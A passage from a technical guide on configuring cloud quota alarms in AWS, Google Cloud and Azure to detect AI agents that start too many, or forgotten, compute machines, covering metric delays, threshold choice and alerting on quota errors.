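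An alert on errors might not have helped either, because Google Cloud publishes usage and limit metrics for the dynamic-route quota in Coop's queries, but no exceeded metric. A beta metric shows whether a region has dropped any routes because of a quota. It would have revealed the fault, but only to somebody who already knew that routes could be dropped.

Coop's solution was to generate the queries with a script. It downloads the list of available metrics, finds each pair of usage and limit, works out which labels they share, and writes a ratio for each pair. It combines the ratios into one alerting policy for each service. The script runs whenever the team applies its Terraform configuration, and picks up new quotas each time. Three more policies cover consumer quotas and alert on allocation usage above 80%, rate usage above 80%, and errors. All the policies run in one central project that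 can read metrics from the other 300.

The engineers made several discoveries that apply to any team monitoring agents this way:

- Google Cloud's example for resource-specific quotas groups the results by a label called resource_container, but Coop found that the label appears as project_id in actual queries. For this reason the GPU query above uses project_id. With the wrong label, PromQL would merge the projects, and might divide the highest usage in one project by the lowest limit in another.
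- Alerts on read-only calls produced constant noise, so Coop excluded them. A team looking for runaway provisioning loses little by doing the same, because reading a list of machines does not create one.
- Gaps between readings made alerts close and reopen repeatedly, which Coop fixed by using the latest reading from the past six hours.
- The Cloud Quotas API, which Coop needed for accurate figures, is off by default. The team now turns it on in every new project.

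This is one company's experience, and a team that runs agents in a single project needs far less. It could begin with the all-regions GPU total, the GPU query and the general query for allocation quotas. Coop's approach is worthwhile when agents can use many services or create their own projects, because then nobody can list in advance which quotas they might fill.

### Azure's two tiers of vCPU quota

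Azure has one main source of quota figures for virtual machines, which makes alerts simpler to set up. It has a vCPU quota for the regional total and another for each machine family, and which is better to monitor depends on what the agent does.

In Microsoft's sample output, five machine families each use between 2 and 8 vCPUs out of a quota of 100. Together they use 29 vCPUs of the regional quota, which is also 100. If an agent spread its machines evenly across those five families, it could fill the regional quota while each family was at 20% of its own, and an alert on any one family would not fire.

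A few expensive machines can use up the quota for their family while adding little to the regional total. Suppose a region has a total quota of 500 vCPUs and a quota of 48 vCPUs for one family of GPU machines. An agent that used all 48 would reach 100% of the family quota but add less than 10 percentage points to regional use. An account that permits GPU machines therefore needs an alert on each GPU family as well as one on the region.

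Azure counts spot machines in a separate regional total, "Total Regional Low-priority vCPUs". Its quota on the number of machines is even less useful than Google Cloud's. In the sample output, seven machines are in use against a limit of 10,000.

Azure counts a machine against the quota until somebody deletes it, even if the customer has shut it down and released its hardware. An alert may therefore remain active after the charge for computing has stopped. A high percentage can also come from old machines that nobody has deleted, so the recipient of an alert needs to check which ones are running.

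### Alert rules on the Quotas page

Microsoft's *Create alerts for quotas* describes how to create an alert rule in the Azure portal. On the Quotas page, the customer opens "My quotas", chooses the Compute provider and selects the name of a quota. The customer then fills in a form with the percentage that triggers the alert (80% by default), a severity, how often to check, an identity for the rule and who to notify.

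The customer can also use the form's Dimensions field to add more quotas and regions to the same rule. One rule could cover the regional total, the spot total and two GPU families in every region where an agent can launch machines. Microsoft recommends this because it costs less than a rule for each quota. But all the quotas in a rule share one percentage, so a team that wants a lower threshold for GPU machines needs a second rule.

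These rules may still be in preview, the stage at which a provider offers a feature without its usual guarantees. rmmartins wrote in August 2025 that Azure had offered them since late 2024, and the portal then still labeled the menu item "Alert rules (Preview)". Microsoft's instructions omit the label but don't announce a general release. A team can check the label in its own portal, but it is more useful to test a new rule by setting the threshold below current utilization. In the region from the sample output, a threshold of 20% should produce a notification straight away.

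Azure's quota monitoring is uneven beyond virtual machines. Microsoft's *Quota monitoring and alerting* mentions quotas for Azure Machine Learning, where an agent might start machines to train models. But the guide to creating alerts says that Compute is the only provider with near-real-time figures, and it warns against using the same queries for disks and image galleries. A program has to request current usage for those resources from a separate API.

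### The query and identity behind a rule

Each rule is a log search rule, meaning Azure runs a saved query at regular intervals and compares the result with a threshold. The query reads the QuotaResources table in Azure Resource Graph, a searchable inventory of a customer's Azure resources.

A customer can also write this query directly. In Microsoft's example, the query first selects the compute usage records for one subscription. Each record contains a list of quotas for a region, so the next step separates the list into one row per quota. The query then reads the current value and the limit in each row and calculates

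usagePercent = current value × 100 / limit.

The last two lines limit the results to the quota named "cores", which is the regional total, in the region westus2. Without them, the query returns a percentage for every compute quota in every region of the subscription. Resource Graph can also search several subscriptions at once, which is useful for companies that give each team its own subscription.

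The rule gets permission to read the table through a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for software so that nobody has to store a password. The identity needs the Reader role, or another role with read access, on the subscription. In rmmartins's instructions, creating the identity and giving it the role are separate steps, so a user can finish the form and still have a rule that cannot read any figures and therefore provides no protection against an agent starting too many machines.

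Microsoft advises customers to use the same identity for all quota rules in a subscription. *Create or edit a log search alert rule* gives a limit of 50 Resource Graph rules per identity, which should be plenty if each rule covers several quotas. However, if the shared identity loses its role, all the rules fail together. An agent with permission to change role assignments could cause this by accident while cleaning up, so withholding that permission is safer.

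### How often to check, and whom to notify

Azure can evaluate a quota rule every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. rmmartins's example uses 15, which is reasonable for a company that wants to know about growth a few days before it runs out of quota. An interval of 5 minutes is better for catching a runaway agent, because the 15-minute interval can delay detection by up to 10 more minutes. Those 10 minutes add about $2 if the agent's machines cost $12.80 an hour, and $100 if they cost $600 an hour.

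Microsoft's *Monitoring & alerting guide* presents the interval as a trade-off between fast responses and noise. Noise is less of a concern with allocation quotas than with most metrics, because the number of vCPUs in use changes only when a person or program creates or deletes a machine.

The same guide suggests cost anomaly alerts for spotting runaway deployments. Those alerts depend on recorded costs, whereas the quota rule counts the machines before their costs are recorded.

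When a rule fires, Azure uses an action group, a reusable list of people to notify and actions to carry out. The group can send an email, post to Microsoft Teams, alert an on-call service such as PagerDuty or start a program. A team can attach the action group it already uses for other emergencies, so a quota alert reaches whoever is on duty. The team should first check what the group does, because Microsoft also suggests using action groups to raise quotas automatically.

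### The three providers compared

A quota's unit affects how well an alert reflects cost. A Google Cloud quota of eight L4 GPUs translates almost directly into a maximum hourly cost. A quota of 96 vCPUs on AWS or Azure may cover several machine types with different numbers of GPUs, so the same utilization can correspond to quite different hourly costs.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
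| Unit counted | vCPUs | vCPUs for most ordinary machines, GPUs for GPU quotas | vCPUs |
| Scope of a quota | One account, region and class of machine | Usually one project and region, by machine family or GPU model, with some totals for all regions | One subscription and region, with a total and a quota for each family |
| GPU machines | As vCPUs | As GPUs | As vCPUs |
| How to compute the ratio | m1/SERVICE_QUOTA(m1)*100 in CloudWatch | Usage metric divided by limit metric in PromQL | Current value × 100 / limit in a Resource Graph query, or a percentage on the Quotas page |
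| What one ratio rule can cover | One class in one region | All regions, and many projects from a central one | Several quotas and regions |
| What has no metric | Resource counts for RDS, Lambda and EKS; no documented class for DL, Trn, HPC and High Memory machines | App Engine and Cloud SQL; metrics for some newer CPU families are still in alpha | No near-real-time figures outside Compute, and none for disks and image galleries |

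## How long a quota alarm takes to fire

A well-configured quota alarm can reach someone within a few minutes of a launch on any of the three providers, but one unsuitable setting can delay it by a day. The detection delay has four parts:

- The publication interval is how often the provider records usage.
- The visibility delay is how long a new reading takes to become available to an alarm.
- The evaluation window is how long usage has to stay above the threshold, plus any wait for the rule to run.
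- Delivery is how long the notification takes to reach a person or program.

Customers have most control over the evaluation window, and most of the avoidable delay comes from there.

### CloudWatch, minute by minute

EC2 publishes its vCPU usage every minute, like AWS's other usage metrics, and AWS's guide to EC2 metrics refers to the same period. Under basic monitoring, EC2 publishes performance metrics for individual machines every five minutes.

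Three settings determine how a CloudWatch alarm uses these readings. As AWS's *Alarm evaluation* explains, the period is the length of time each data point covers. Evaluation Periods, or N, is the number of recent data points the alarm considers, and Datapoints to Alarm, or M, is how many of them must be over the threshold for it to fire. Those M data points don't have to be consecutive, so a "2 out of 3" alarm fires if the first and third are over the threshold and the second is not. CloudWatch normally checks an alarm like this every minute, but only once an hour if the N periods add up to more than a day.

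*Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation*, an article on AWS's support forum, re:Post, describes a 3-out-of-3 alarm with one-minute periods. The metric rises above the threshold at 10:00. The data points for the first three minutes arrive at 10:02, 10:03 and 10:04, and the alarm fires when the third arrives. A 1-out-of-1 alarm, like the GPU alarm described earlier, would have fired at 10:02.

The article recommends 2 out of 3 for most alarms, because it prevents a brief spike from waking someone up. That matters less for vCPU usage, which stays high until someone stops the machines. However, a routine deployment may cross the threshold for a minute because it starts new machines before stopping the old ones. If this happens often, 2 out of 3 is a reasonable choice and delays the alarm by about a minute.

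Copying settings from a different kind of alarm can cause a longer delay. For high processor load, the same article suggests five-minute periods, the Average statistic and 3 out of 3. Suppose a quota alarm at 80% uses these settings, and a launch raises utilization from 75% to 87.5%. A five-minute average passes 80% once three of its five readings are high. The oldest of the three periods therefore needs three high readings, and the two later periods add five each, for a total of 13 minutes. The last reading takes a minute to arrive, so the alarm fires after about 14 minutes. If utilization was only 40% before the launch, all 15 readings have to be high and the delay is about 16 minutes.

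### One minute and one day on Google Cloud

According to its list of metrics, Google Cloud samples allocation usage every 60 seconds but the quota limit, the other part of the utilization ratio, only once a day. If usage doesn't change, Google Cloud repeats the last value at least every 24 hours.

The list gives no visibility delay for allocation usage. According to Google Cloud's *Behavior of metric-based alerting policies*, most of the provider's own metrics take 60 seconds to become visible, and alert calculations can take up to another 5 minutes and 30 seconds. The customer's retest window adds to this delay, because an alert opens only after every measurement in that window has been over the threshold.

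A PromQL policy can run every 30 seconds. For a ratio, Google Cloud recommends a retest window of at least twice that interval, because shorter ones can cause false alerts. With a one-minute window, the longest expected delay is

1 (sampling) + 1 (visibility) + 5.5 (calculation) + 1 (retest) = 8.5 minutes

before delivery. Many alerts should arrive sooner, since 5.5 minutes is the upper limit for the calculation.

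The ratio can also be wrong because the limit is sampled only once a day. If a team reduces a region's quota from 144 CPUs to 72 while an agent is using 60, the true utilization is 83%, but an alert that still uses the old limit calculates 42% and may not fire for up to a day. After a quota increase, the calculated utilization is too high and can cause a false alert. An alert on a fixed number of CPUs avoids both problems because it uses only the one-minute usage metric.

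### The sample policy that waits a day

Google Cloud's guide to quota metrics includes a sample policy that alerts on allocation usage as an absolute number rather than a percentage. It monitors the identity service, but a reader could easily switch it to Compute Engine and leave everything else unchanged. The policy's rolling window and retest window are both 86,400 seconds (24 hours).

The retest window causes the delay. If an agent crosses the threshold at 10:00 on Monday, the alert cannot open until about 10:00 on Tuesday. Even then, it opens only if usage has stayed above the threshold the whole time, because a single lower measurement restarts the wait. An agent that ran excess machines for 20 hours and then deleted them would never trigger the alert. At the $12.80 an hour used in the earlier example, those machines would cost $256.

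The guide justifies the rolling window by giving this metric's sampling interval as 1,440 minutes, or one day, but the metric list gives it as 60 seconds. The guide's figure probably comes from the other interval in the list, the 24 hours within which Google Cloud repeats an unchanged value. One day is therefore the longest normal gap between readings while usage stays the same. A new launch changes the usage, so a new reading should follow within about a minute.

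This makes the one-day rolling window sensible and the one-day retest window a mistake for catching a runaway agent. The policy uses the "next older" function, which takes the most recent reading in the rolling window, so a long window bridges the gaps between readings without delaying the response to a new one. Anyone copying the policy should keep the rolling window but set the retest window to "No retest", so that a single high value opens the alert.

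The same gaps probably explain why Coop's alerts kept closing and reopening until its engineers used the latest reading from the past six hours. A longer look-back would cover more of the possible gap, but if a PromQL policy's look-back exceeds 25 hours, Google Cloud evaluates the policy at most once every five minutes and doesn't allow a retest window.

### Azure and the three providers compared

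On Azure, most of the known delay is the wait for the rule's next check, which can take up to 5 or 15 minutes depending on its setting. Microsoft doesn't say how often it publishes its near-real-time compute figures, so the total delay is longer by an unknown amount. A team can measure the total by setting the threshold just above current usage, starting one small machine and timing the notification. The same test works on the other two providers.

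The following table adds up the parts for a good and a bad configuration at each provider. The last column assumes the machines cost $600 an hour from the moment usage crosses the threshold. If the agent keeps launching more, the cost will be higher.

| Alarm | Publication and visibility | Evaluation | Total before delivery | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, one-minute Maximum, 1 out of 1 | About 2 minutes | No further wait | About 2 minutes | $20 |
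| AWS, five-minute Average, 3 out of 3 | About 2 minutes | 12 to 14 minutes more | 14 to 16 minutes | $140 to $160 |
| Google Cloud, PromQL ratio, one-minute retest | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 6.5 minutes | Up to 8.5 minutes | Up to $85 |
| Google Cloud, sample policy copied unchanged | Up to 2 minutes | 24 hours, plus up to 5.5 minutes | Just over 24 hours | About $14,400 |
| Azure, checked every 5 minutes | Near-real-time, no figure | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes, plus the unknown part | $50 or more |
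| Azure, checked every 15 minutes | Near-real-time, no figure | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes, plus the unknown part | $150 or more |

On AWS, the time a machine takes to start comes on top, because AWS counts it only once it is running.

Delivering the notification usually adds little delay, but it can fail. Google Cloud warns that emails and text messages sometimes take minutes to arrive, and that delivery of text and Slack messages isn't guaranteed. Using at least two channels is safer for an expensive GPU quota.

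### Late readings and missing ones

A CloudWatch alarm evaluates the data available when it runs, but some data arrives later. AWS re:Post's *How do I troubleshoot inconsistent CloudWatch metric values, data gaps* gives an example in which a service publishes a value of 5 for 10:00 and the alarm evaluates it. At 10:03 the service adds values of 4 and 3 for the same minute. The graph now shows an average of 4, while the alarm's history still shows 5. Anyone investigating why a quota alarm did or didn't fire should check the history rather than the graph.

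A late reading of vCPU usage should normally delay the alarm by only a few minutes. If the alarm misses a high count at 10:00 and the machines are still running at 10:01, the next reading is also high. An alarm on errors may miss them entirely, because they may have stopped by the next reading.

Missing readings are a bigger problem, particularly for a machine family that the account has never used. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four ways to handle a gap: CloudWatch can treat it as good, treat it as bad, keep the alarm's current state, or treat it as missing. By default, CloudWatch treats the gap as missing, and an alarm that finds no data at all changes to INSUFFICIENT_DATA.

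How an alarm treats gaps in its data matters most when it needs several high readings to fire. Suppose a 3-out-of-3 alarm's only data is one high reading followed by two gaps. It fires if it treats gaps as missing or bad, but stays in the OK state if it treats them as good. A 1-out-of-1 alarm needs only one high reading, so it can safely treat gaps as good, as the GPU alarm described earlier does.

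However, treating missing data as good can hide a typing error. If someone creates an alarm before any machine in the family has launched and mistypes the class, the alarm will never receive data and will keep showing OK. With the default setting, it would show INSUFFICIENT_DATA, which could prompt someone to check. The surest test is to start one small machine in that family and confirm that a reading appears.

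That first reading may be slow. AWS re:Post advises allowing up to 15 minutes for new metrics to appear in CloudWatch. An alarm may receive the data before a person can see it, but the two-minute estimate is less certain for a family's first launch. An idle family's metric disappears from CloudWatch's lists after two weeks without new data, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon EC2 API requests using Amazon CloudWatch*, although a customer can still retrieve it by command.

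On Google Cloud, a quota produces no usage data until some usage is recorded. A query for the ratio of usage to limit therefore returns nothing before the first launch, and it also needs a reading of the limit. Because the limit is sampled daily, the first result might be delayed in a new project, so it is worth checking the ratio before giving an agent access.

### One notice per crossing

A CloudWatch alarm sends its notification when its state changes. AWS's *Alarm actions* says the alarm does not repeat the action while the condition persists, even for days (alarms that resize a group of machines are an exception). If an agent raises utilization to 87.5% at 10:00 and to 100% at 10:20, the team receives one message, about the first increase. The same alarm sends another message only after usage falls below the threshold and crosses it again.

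This can leave a team without any warning. Suppose an alarm is set at 80% and ordinary work has kept the account at 85% for a month. The alarm went off on the first day, and somebody decided that the usage was fine. When an agent then uses the remaining 15%, the alarm doesn't go off again. A team should therefore change the threshold of any alarm that stays in the alarm state for more than a day or two, or add a second alarm with a higher threshold.

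Google Cloud can send repeated notifications while an alert remains open, but the customer has to turn them on. It also opens a separate alert for each time series, so if an agent fills its quota in one region and moves to another, a policy that covers both regions sends a new notification for the second.

Users can also silence alarms deliberately. CloudWatch can mute notifications during set periods, such as maintenance, and Google Cloud can snooze a policy. An agent may keep working through a maintenance period, so a team should leave its quota alarms out of any general mute.

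### When the metrics themselves failed

All these delays assume that the provider is publishing its metrics. IsDown's *Intermittent missing or delayed EC2 instance and status check metrics* (2026) reproduces AWS's status updates from an incident in its Northern Virginia region (us-east-1) on 25 February 2026. AWS announced at 18:14 UTC that metrics for EC2 machines and their health checks were intermittently late or missing. It traced the fault to the subsystem that publishes EC2 metrics to CloudWatch and reported at 20:33 that the metrics had recovered. IsDown puts the total duration at about 2.7 hours.

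EC2's API kept working during the disruption, so an agent could have continued to launch machines while some alarms had no current data. At $600 an hour, 2.7 hours would cost $1,620. AWS's updates concern metrics for individual machines and do not mention the vCPU usage metric, which may reach CloudWatch by a different route, so it is unclear whether the fault delayed any quota alarms.

AWS warned that alarms might change to INSUFFICIENT_DATA and start automated actions even though the machines were healthy. It advised customers to treat that state as missing data, not as a breach, especially if an alarm can stop or terminate machines. A quota alarm that treats missing data as good would instead have shown OK while it had no data.

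One remedy is a separate alarm that only reports missing data. It should monitor a machine class that always has something running, usually the standard one, keep the default setting for gaps, and send a message when its state becomes INSUFFICIENT_DATA. That message should go to a person and should not stop any machines. AWS also worked to fill in the delayed readings afterwards, so a later graph may show high usage at a time when the alarm had not yet received the readings.

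### The added delay of third-party tools

Many companies monitor several clouds through one third-party product. These products often collect each provider's metrics on a schedule, which adds to the delay. Datadog's *Cloud Metric Delay* gives the following general figures for cloud metrics.

| Source of the metrics | Typical delay before they appear in Datadog |
|---|---|
| AWS, one-minute metrics | 10 to 12 minutes |
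| AWS, five-minute metrics | 15 to 20 minutes |
| AWS, through a metric stream | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Google Cloud | 7 to 8 minutes |
| Azure | 4 to 5 minutes |

The delay for AWS comes mostly from Datadog, which by default collects most AWS metrics every 10 minutes. A metric stream avoids this delay because AWS sends readings as they become available. The Azure figure may not apply to quotas, because Azure's quota rules use a different data source from its ordinary metrics.

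The alert rule can add further delay. For monitors based on AWS metrics, Datadog often recommends an evaluation delay of 900 seconds, so that late data has time to arrive. The rule then evaluates readings that are 15 minutes old, even if they reached Datadog sooner.

Other products have similar or longer delays. OpsRamp warns that alerts may come up to 15 minutes after an event, with 10 minutes from the provider's delay and 5 from OpsRamp's own collection interval. Site24x7 collects Google Cloud quota data only every three hours, which is adequate for planning quota increases but far too slow for a runaway agent. Machines at $600 an hour would cost $1,800 in that time. A team can keep its third-party product for an overview and create urgent alarms with the cloud provider, which can send them to the same on-call service.

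### Counting launches from audit logs

A usage metric shows how many vCPUs are running but not who started them. An audit log, such as AWS's CloudTrail, records each request and the credentials used to make it. A program that receives each log entry as it arrives could react to a launch before the next usage reading and identify the agent responsible.

However, the customer has to do the counting. The program must start from a correct count, read the number of machines in each request, ignore failed requests, convert machine types into vCPUs and subtract every machine that later stops. If it misses an entry, its total stays wrong until somebody corrects it, whereas the provider's usage metric gives a fresh total every minute.

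Counting only launches over a short period is easier because it needs no running total. A rule might send a warning when one agent requests more than 20 machines in ten minutes, however many were already running. This can catch a sudden burst well before utilization reaches 80%, but it will miss machines that an agent starts gradually and leaves running, so it works best alongside a quota alarm.

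Whether the log gives a faster warning depends on how the customer processes it. AWS offers log alarms, which run a query over log data on a schedule and apply the M-out-of-N rule to the results, so the schedule adds back some of the delay. On Google Cloud, a program could count launches and publish the total as its own metric. According to Google Cloud's *Retention and latency of metric data*, such values typically become visible within 3 to 7 seconds. An ordinary alerting policy on that metric can still take up to 5.5 minutes to calculate, so the program should send the notification itself if the warning must arrive sooner.

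Google Cloud's built-in count of API requests is a poor substitute for the log. Google Cloud samples it every minute, but the readings can take up to 30 minutes to appear. The rate quota metric also counts calls, and its readings appear within four minutes. Neither metric shows how many machines a call created.

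## Choosing a threshold that leaves time to act

A quota alarm that takes two minutes to arrive leaves time to act if the agent needs an hour to fill the quota, but not if it needs only one minute. The threshold determines how much of the quota is still free when the alarm fires. The usual 80% threshold works when the number of small machines grows steadily, but it may give no warning with large GPU machines.

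### Lead time

The lead time is the time from the moment usage crosses the threshold until the quota is full. If Q is the quota in vCPUs, t the threshold as a fraction and r the growth in vCPUs per minute, then

lead time = (1 − t)Q / r.

The numerator, (1 − t)Q, is the quota left when usage reaches the threshold. With a quota Q of 1,000 vCPUs, a threshold t of 0.8 and a growth rate r of 20 vCPUs per minute, the agent has 200 vCPUs left and uses them up in 10 minutes.

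The notification arrives before the quota is full only if the detection delay (publication, evaluation and delivery) is shorter than the lead time. The one-minute CloudWatch alarm described earlier takes about 2 minutes, which leaves about 8 of the 10 minutes to act. A Google Cloud ratio alert can take 8.5 minutes, which leaves only 1.5. A CloudWatch alarm that waits for three high five-minute averages takes about 15 minutes, so it arrives after the quota is full.

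A team can also start from the time it needs. If detection and response together take D minutes, the threshold must satisfy

t < 1 − rD/Q.

Suppose the quota is 1,000 vCPUs, detection takes 2 minutes, and the person on call needs another 15 to respond. An agent adding 20 vCPUs per minute would add 340 in those 17 minutes, so the threshold has to be below 66% of the quota. At 60 vCPUs per minute, the agent would add 1,020, more than the whole quota, so no threshold would leave enough time.

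The growth rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because runaways are unplanned. Attacks give some idea of what is possible. In one campaign, intruders with stolen AWS credentials had cryptocurrency miners running within 10 minutes of first gaining access (The Hacker News, 2025). They had to explore the account first, but an agent with a working template may not need to.

An alarm that arrives too late for anyone to act before the quota fills is still useful. At 5 cents per vCPU per hour, a full quota of 1,000 vCPUs costs $50 an hour, so a notification that arrives 6 minutes too late adds $5 to the bill. Stopping the machines that day instead of at the end of the month saves much more. Lead time matters more when the machines are expensive, or when other systems share the quota and can't launch machines once it is full.

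### Large machines and the 80% threshold

The formula assumes that usage rises smoothly, but it rises by one machine at a time. According to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, a p6-b200.48xlarge, one of AWS's largest GPU machines, uses 192 vCPUs. If the quota for P machines is 768 vCPUs, four of them fill it:

| Machines running | vCPUs in use | Utilization | Alarm at 80% | Alarm at 70% |
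|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 25% | OK | OK |
| 2 | 384 | 50% | OK | OK |
| 3 | 576 | 75% | OK | Fires |
| 4 | 768 | 100% | Fires | Already in alarm |

The 80% alarm fires only when the quota is full, because the remaining 20% is about 154 vCPUs, less than one machine uses. A single launch takes usage from below the threshold to the full quota.

If s is the size of one machine, utilization just before the last launch is 1 − s/Q. To fire while there is still room for another machine, the threshold must lie below that value:

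t < 1 − s/Q.

Here the limit is 75%. A threshold of exactly 75% is too high, because the alarm fires only when utilization exceeds the threshold. To leave room for two machines, the threshold must be below 1 − 2s/Q, which is 50% here. In the earlier example of 8-vCPU machines in a quota of 64, the limit is 87.5%, so 80% worked.

The rule is exact only when the quota is a multiple of the machine size. With a quota of 800 vCPUs, the rule allows any threshold below 76%, but three of the large machines use 72% of the quota and four use 96%. An alarm at 74% would fire only after the fourth machine launches, when there is no room for a fifth. A safer method is to list the utilization after each launch, as in the table, and choose a threshold below the second-to-last value.

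The relevant machine size is that of the largest machine the agent has permission to start, which may not be the one it normally uses. AWS gives the example of a team that requests a quota of 272 vCPUs to test five P machines with 16 vCPUs each and two with 96. AWS notes that the team could later replace the two larger machines with a single p6-b200.48xlarge without a new request. If an agent started that machine alone, utilization would reach 71%, and a second would not fit, so an alarm at 80% would never fire.

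Microsoft suggests setting alarms at several thresholds, such as 70%, 85% and 95% of the quota. If usage grows gradually, these give three separate warnings. If four large machines of equal size fill the quota, there are only two separate warnings, because the third machine triggers the 70% alarm and the fourth triggers the other two together.

A low threshold can conflict with how a team sizes its quota. AWS recommends requesting enough vCPUs for current and planned use, plus a buffer of 10% to 30%. Once the planned machines are running, utilization is between 77% and 91%, so an 80% alarm may already be on during ordinary work and would then give no new warning of a runaway.

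### One large request and one forgotten machine

An agent can request its whole quota in a single call. According to AWS's *RunInstances* reference page, that call specifies both a minimum and a maximum number of machines. If the data centre has too little capacity for the maximum, AWS starts as many machines as it can, provided that it can supply the minimum. A request for between one and four GPU machines may therefore produce any number in that range, depending on what AWS has free.

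With a single large request, the lead time is close to zero at any threshold. AWS limits how fast an account can launch machines, but this probably offers little protection, since AWS's page on the limit also advises splitting a request for 500 machines into five requests for 100 so that they start faster. The alarm can then only shorten the time that the machines run, so a team that can't afford to run its full quota for an hour should have a smaller quota.

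The opposite problem is that a few expensive machines may never reach the threshold. Suppose each of the 192-vCPU machines costs $100 an hour, and the agent finishes its task but leaves one running. Utilization stays at 25%, and after 30 days the machine has cost $72,000. If the agent had started all four and someone had stopped them after half an hour, they would have cost $200. A percentage alarm may therefore miss a mistake that costs far more than the sudden ones it is good at catching.

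The remedy is a low threshold with a long wait. On CloudWatch, an alarm could use the Minimum statistic, one-hour periods, a threshold of zero and 12 out of 12 data points. It would fire once at least one machine in the family had been running for about 12 hours, by which time the bill would be roughly $1,200 in this example. The 24-hour retest window in Google Cloud's sample policy is far too slow for a burst, but it would also work here. Neither alarm can distinguish an idle machine from one doing a long job, so the recipient has to check.

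### Alarms on an absolute count

An absolute alarm fires at a fixed number of vCPUs or GPUs, regardless of the quota. The strictest version fires when any GPU machine is running. It suits an agent that writes code or documents and has no reason to use a GPU, because almost every notification would be worth reading. For an agent that trains models every day, it would fire for every normal job.

In that case the threshold should be just above normal use. Google Cloud's sample policy sets it at 2.5 because the test system normally stays slightly below that. If an agent's task needs two machines with 8 vCPUs each, an alarm on more than 16 vCPUs fires when a third machine starts, whether the quota is 64 or 6,400. The lead time is then (Q − A)/r, where A is the threshold in vCPUs.

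A related rule uses the type of machine instead of the vCPU total. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) quotes Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, who recommends an alert whenever the audit log shows the launch of a large machine type. These alerts arrive within minutes and work even if one large machine replaces several small ones and leaves the vCPU total unchanged. They produce few false alarms if the agent normally uses small machines, but an agent could start hundreds of small machines without triggering the rule.

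An absolute threshold has to change when the work changes. Before turning on the alarm, a team can look at a graph of the past few weeks and count how many times usage crossed the proposed threshold. If usage crossed it every Monday morning, the team will soon ignore the alarm.

### Alarms on the rate of growth

A growth alarm compares each reading with the one before. AWS's *Math expressions with metrics* describes DIFF(m1), which gives the change since the previous reading, and RATE(m1), which gives that change per second. An alarm on DIFF(m1) greater than 150 would fire when a single 192-vCPU machine started, even with usage at only 25% of the quota.

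Growth alarms catch sudden bursts well but gradual growth poorly. An agent adding 20 vCPUs per minute fills a quota of 1,000 in 50 minutes without ever adding more than 150 between readings. A ten-minute period would show this growth as steps of 200 vCPUs but would also delay the alarm. Growth alarms also can't catch forgotten machines, because a machine that is already running doesn't increase usage further.

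A single launch request may produce one high value of DIFF followed by zeros, so a "2 out of 3" alarm might never fire. A "1 out of 1" or "1 out of 3" setting avoids this.

Missing readings are another difficulty. AWS warns that alarms on RATE can behave unpredictably when data is sparse, as it is for a GPU family that is usually idle. DIFF probably returns no value at the first launch, when there may be no earlier reading to compare with. FILL(m1, 0) replaces missing readings with zeros, but if a reading goes missing while machines are running, usage appears to fall to zero and jump back, which can cause a false alarm. For a family that is normally idle, an absolute alarm is simpler and more reliable.

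Ordinary scaling is the main source of false alarms. Many applications add machines automatically when traffic rises, and in vCPU counts this can look the same as an agent in a loop. AWS gives an example from CloudTrail Insights, a feature that detects unusual activity in the audit log. An account that normally made one launch call every 500 minutes suddenly averaged six per minute, and an investigation found that automatic scaling had worked as intended.

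CloudTrail Insights compares the number of calls per minute in each region with a baseline (AWS, *Working with CloudTrail Insights*, 2025). It can therefore catch an agent that repeats a launch command, but it cannot catch one that starts 100 machines in a single call. The CallCount metric has the same limitation.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection replaces the fixed threshold with a range that the monitoring service calculates from past readings. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* describes a model that trains on up to two weeks of data and looks for hourly, daily and weekly patterns. If an application doubles its machines every morning, the model can learn that pattern, so anomaly detection produces fewer false alarms than a growth alarm would.

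The width of the range is set in standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), and the default is 2. If deviations followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary readings would lie above the range by chance, or 33 minutes a day with a reading every minute. Real vCPU counts are less random, but a range of 3 or 4 standard deviations, or a requirement for several high readings in a row, is still a sensible start. A wider range will miss more small launches, however.

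An anomaly detection model needs a history that a new account doesn't have. According to AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection*, the range for a new model can take up to 3 hours to appear, and training can take up to two weeks. Agents also often do one-off jobs, and AWS acknowledges that the model can't represent one-time events such as Black Friday, so an unusual but legitimate task would trigger an alarm.

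CloudWatch retrains its anomaly detection model when a metric changes suddenly, so the expected range may shift to include usage from machines that an agent leaves running. AWS lets customers exclude periods from training, and it is worth excluding the period of an incident, but someone has to notice the incident first.

A simpler method on the same page, written in PromQL, shows the speed of this adaptation most clearly. Its upper limit is the median of the past hour plus three standard deviations. If usage has been flat, the limit equals current usage, and the first new machine pushes usage above it. If the agent then adds machines at a constant rate, the new readings raise both the median and the standard deviation, and the limit overtakes actual usage after about half an hour. The alert would close while the agent was still adding machines, so the recipient should check the machine count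 before assuming the problem is solved.

### Refused requests as a signal

Quota errors can reveal a problem that a percentage alarm misses. If an agent is running three of the four large GPU machines its quota allows and asks for two more, AWS refuses both. Utilization stays at 75%, so an 80% alarm doesn't fire, but the error shows that the agent tried to run five machines.

Google Cloud publishes such errors as a metric, while on AWS a customer can look for them in the audit log. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* lists three that matter here:

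- VcpuLimitExceeded means that the account has reached its vCPU limit for on-demand machines.
- MaxSpotInstanceCountExceeded means that it has reached its limit for spot machines.
- InstanceLimitExceeded means that it has reached its limit on machines running at once, and can also follow an attempt to reserve capacity.

The error code RequestLimitExceeded means the account made too many API calls. InsufficientInstanceCapacity means AWS had no machines to offer, which is common when GPUs are scarce, so including it in the alarm would cause false alarms.

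EventBridge, an AWS service that passes events to other programs, can use a rule to select the relevant log entries and send a notification. Classmethod's Japanese tutorial, *EC2インスタンス起動時のキャパシティ不足エラーを通知してみる*, shows how to write such a rule for launches that fail because AWS is short of capacity. A team can adapt it by replacing the error code with the three listed above. AWS sometimes adds the prefix "Client." to its codes, so the rule should match both forms. The team can test the rule by deliberately causing a launch to fail.

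An alarm on quota errors also works with a quota of zero. The agent's request fails, so the team learns about the mistake without paying for any resources. With a larger quota, an agent that requests exactly what remains doesn't cause an error, so the alarm doesn't fire.

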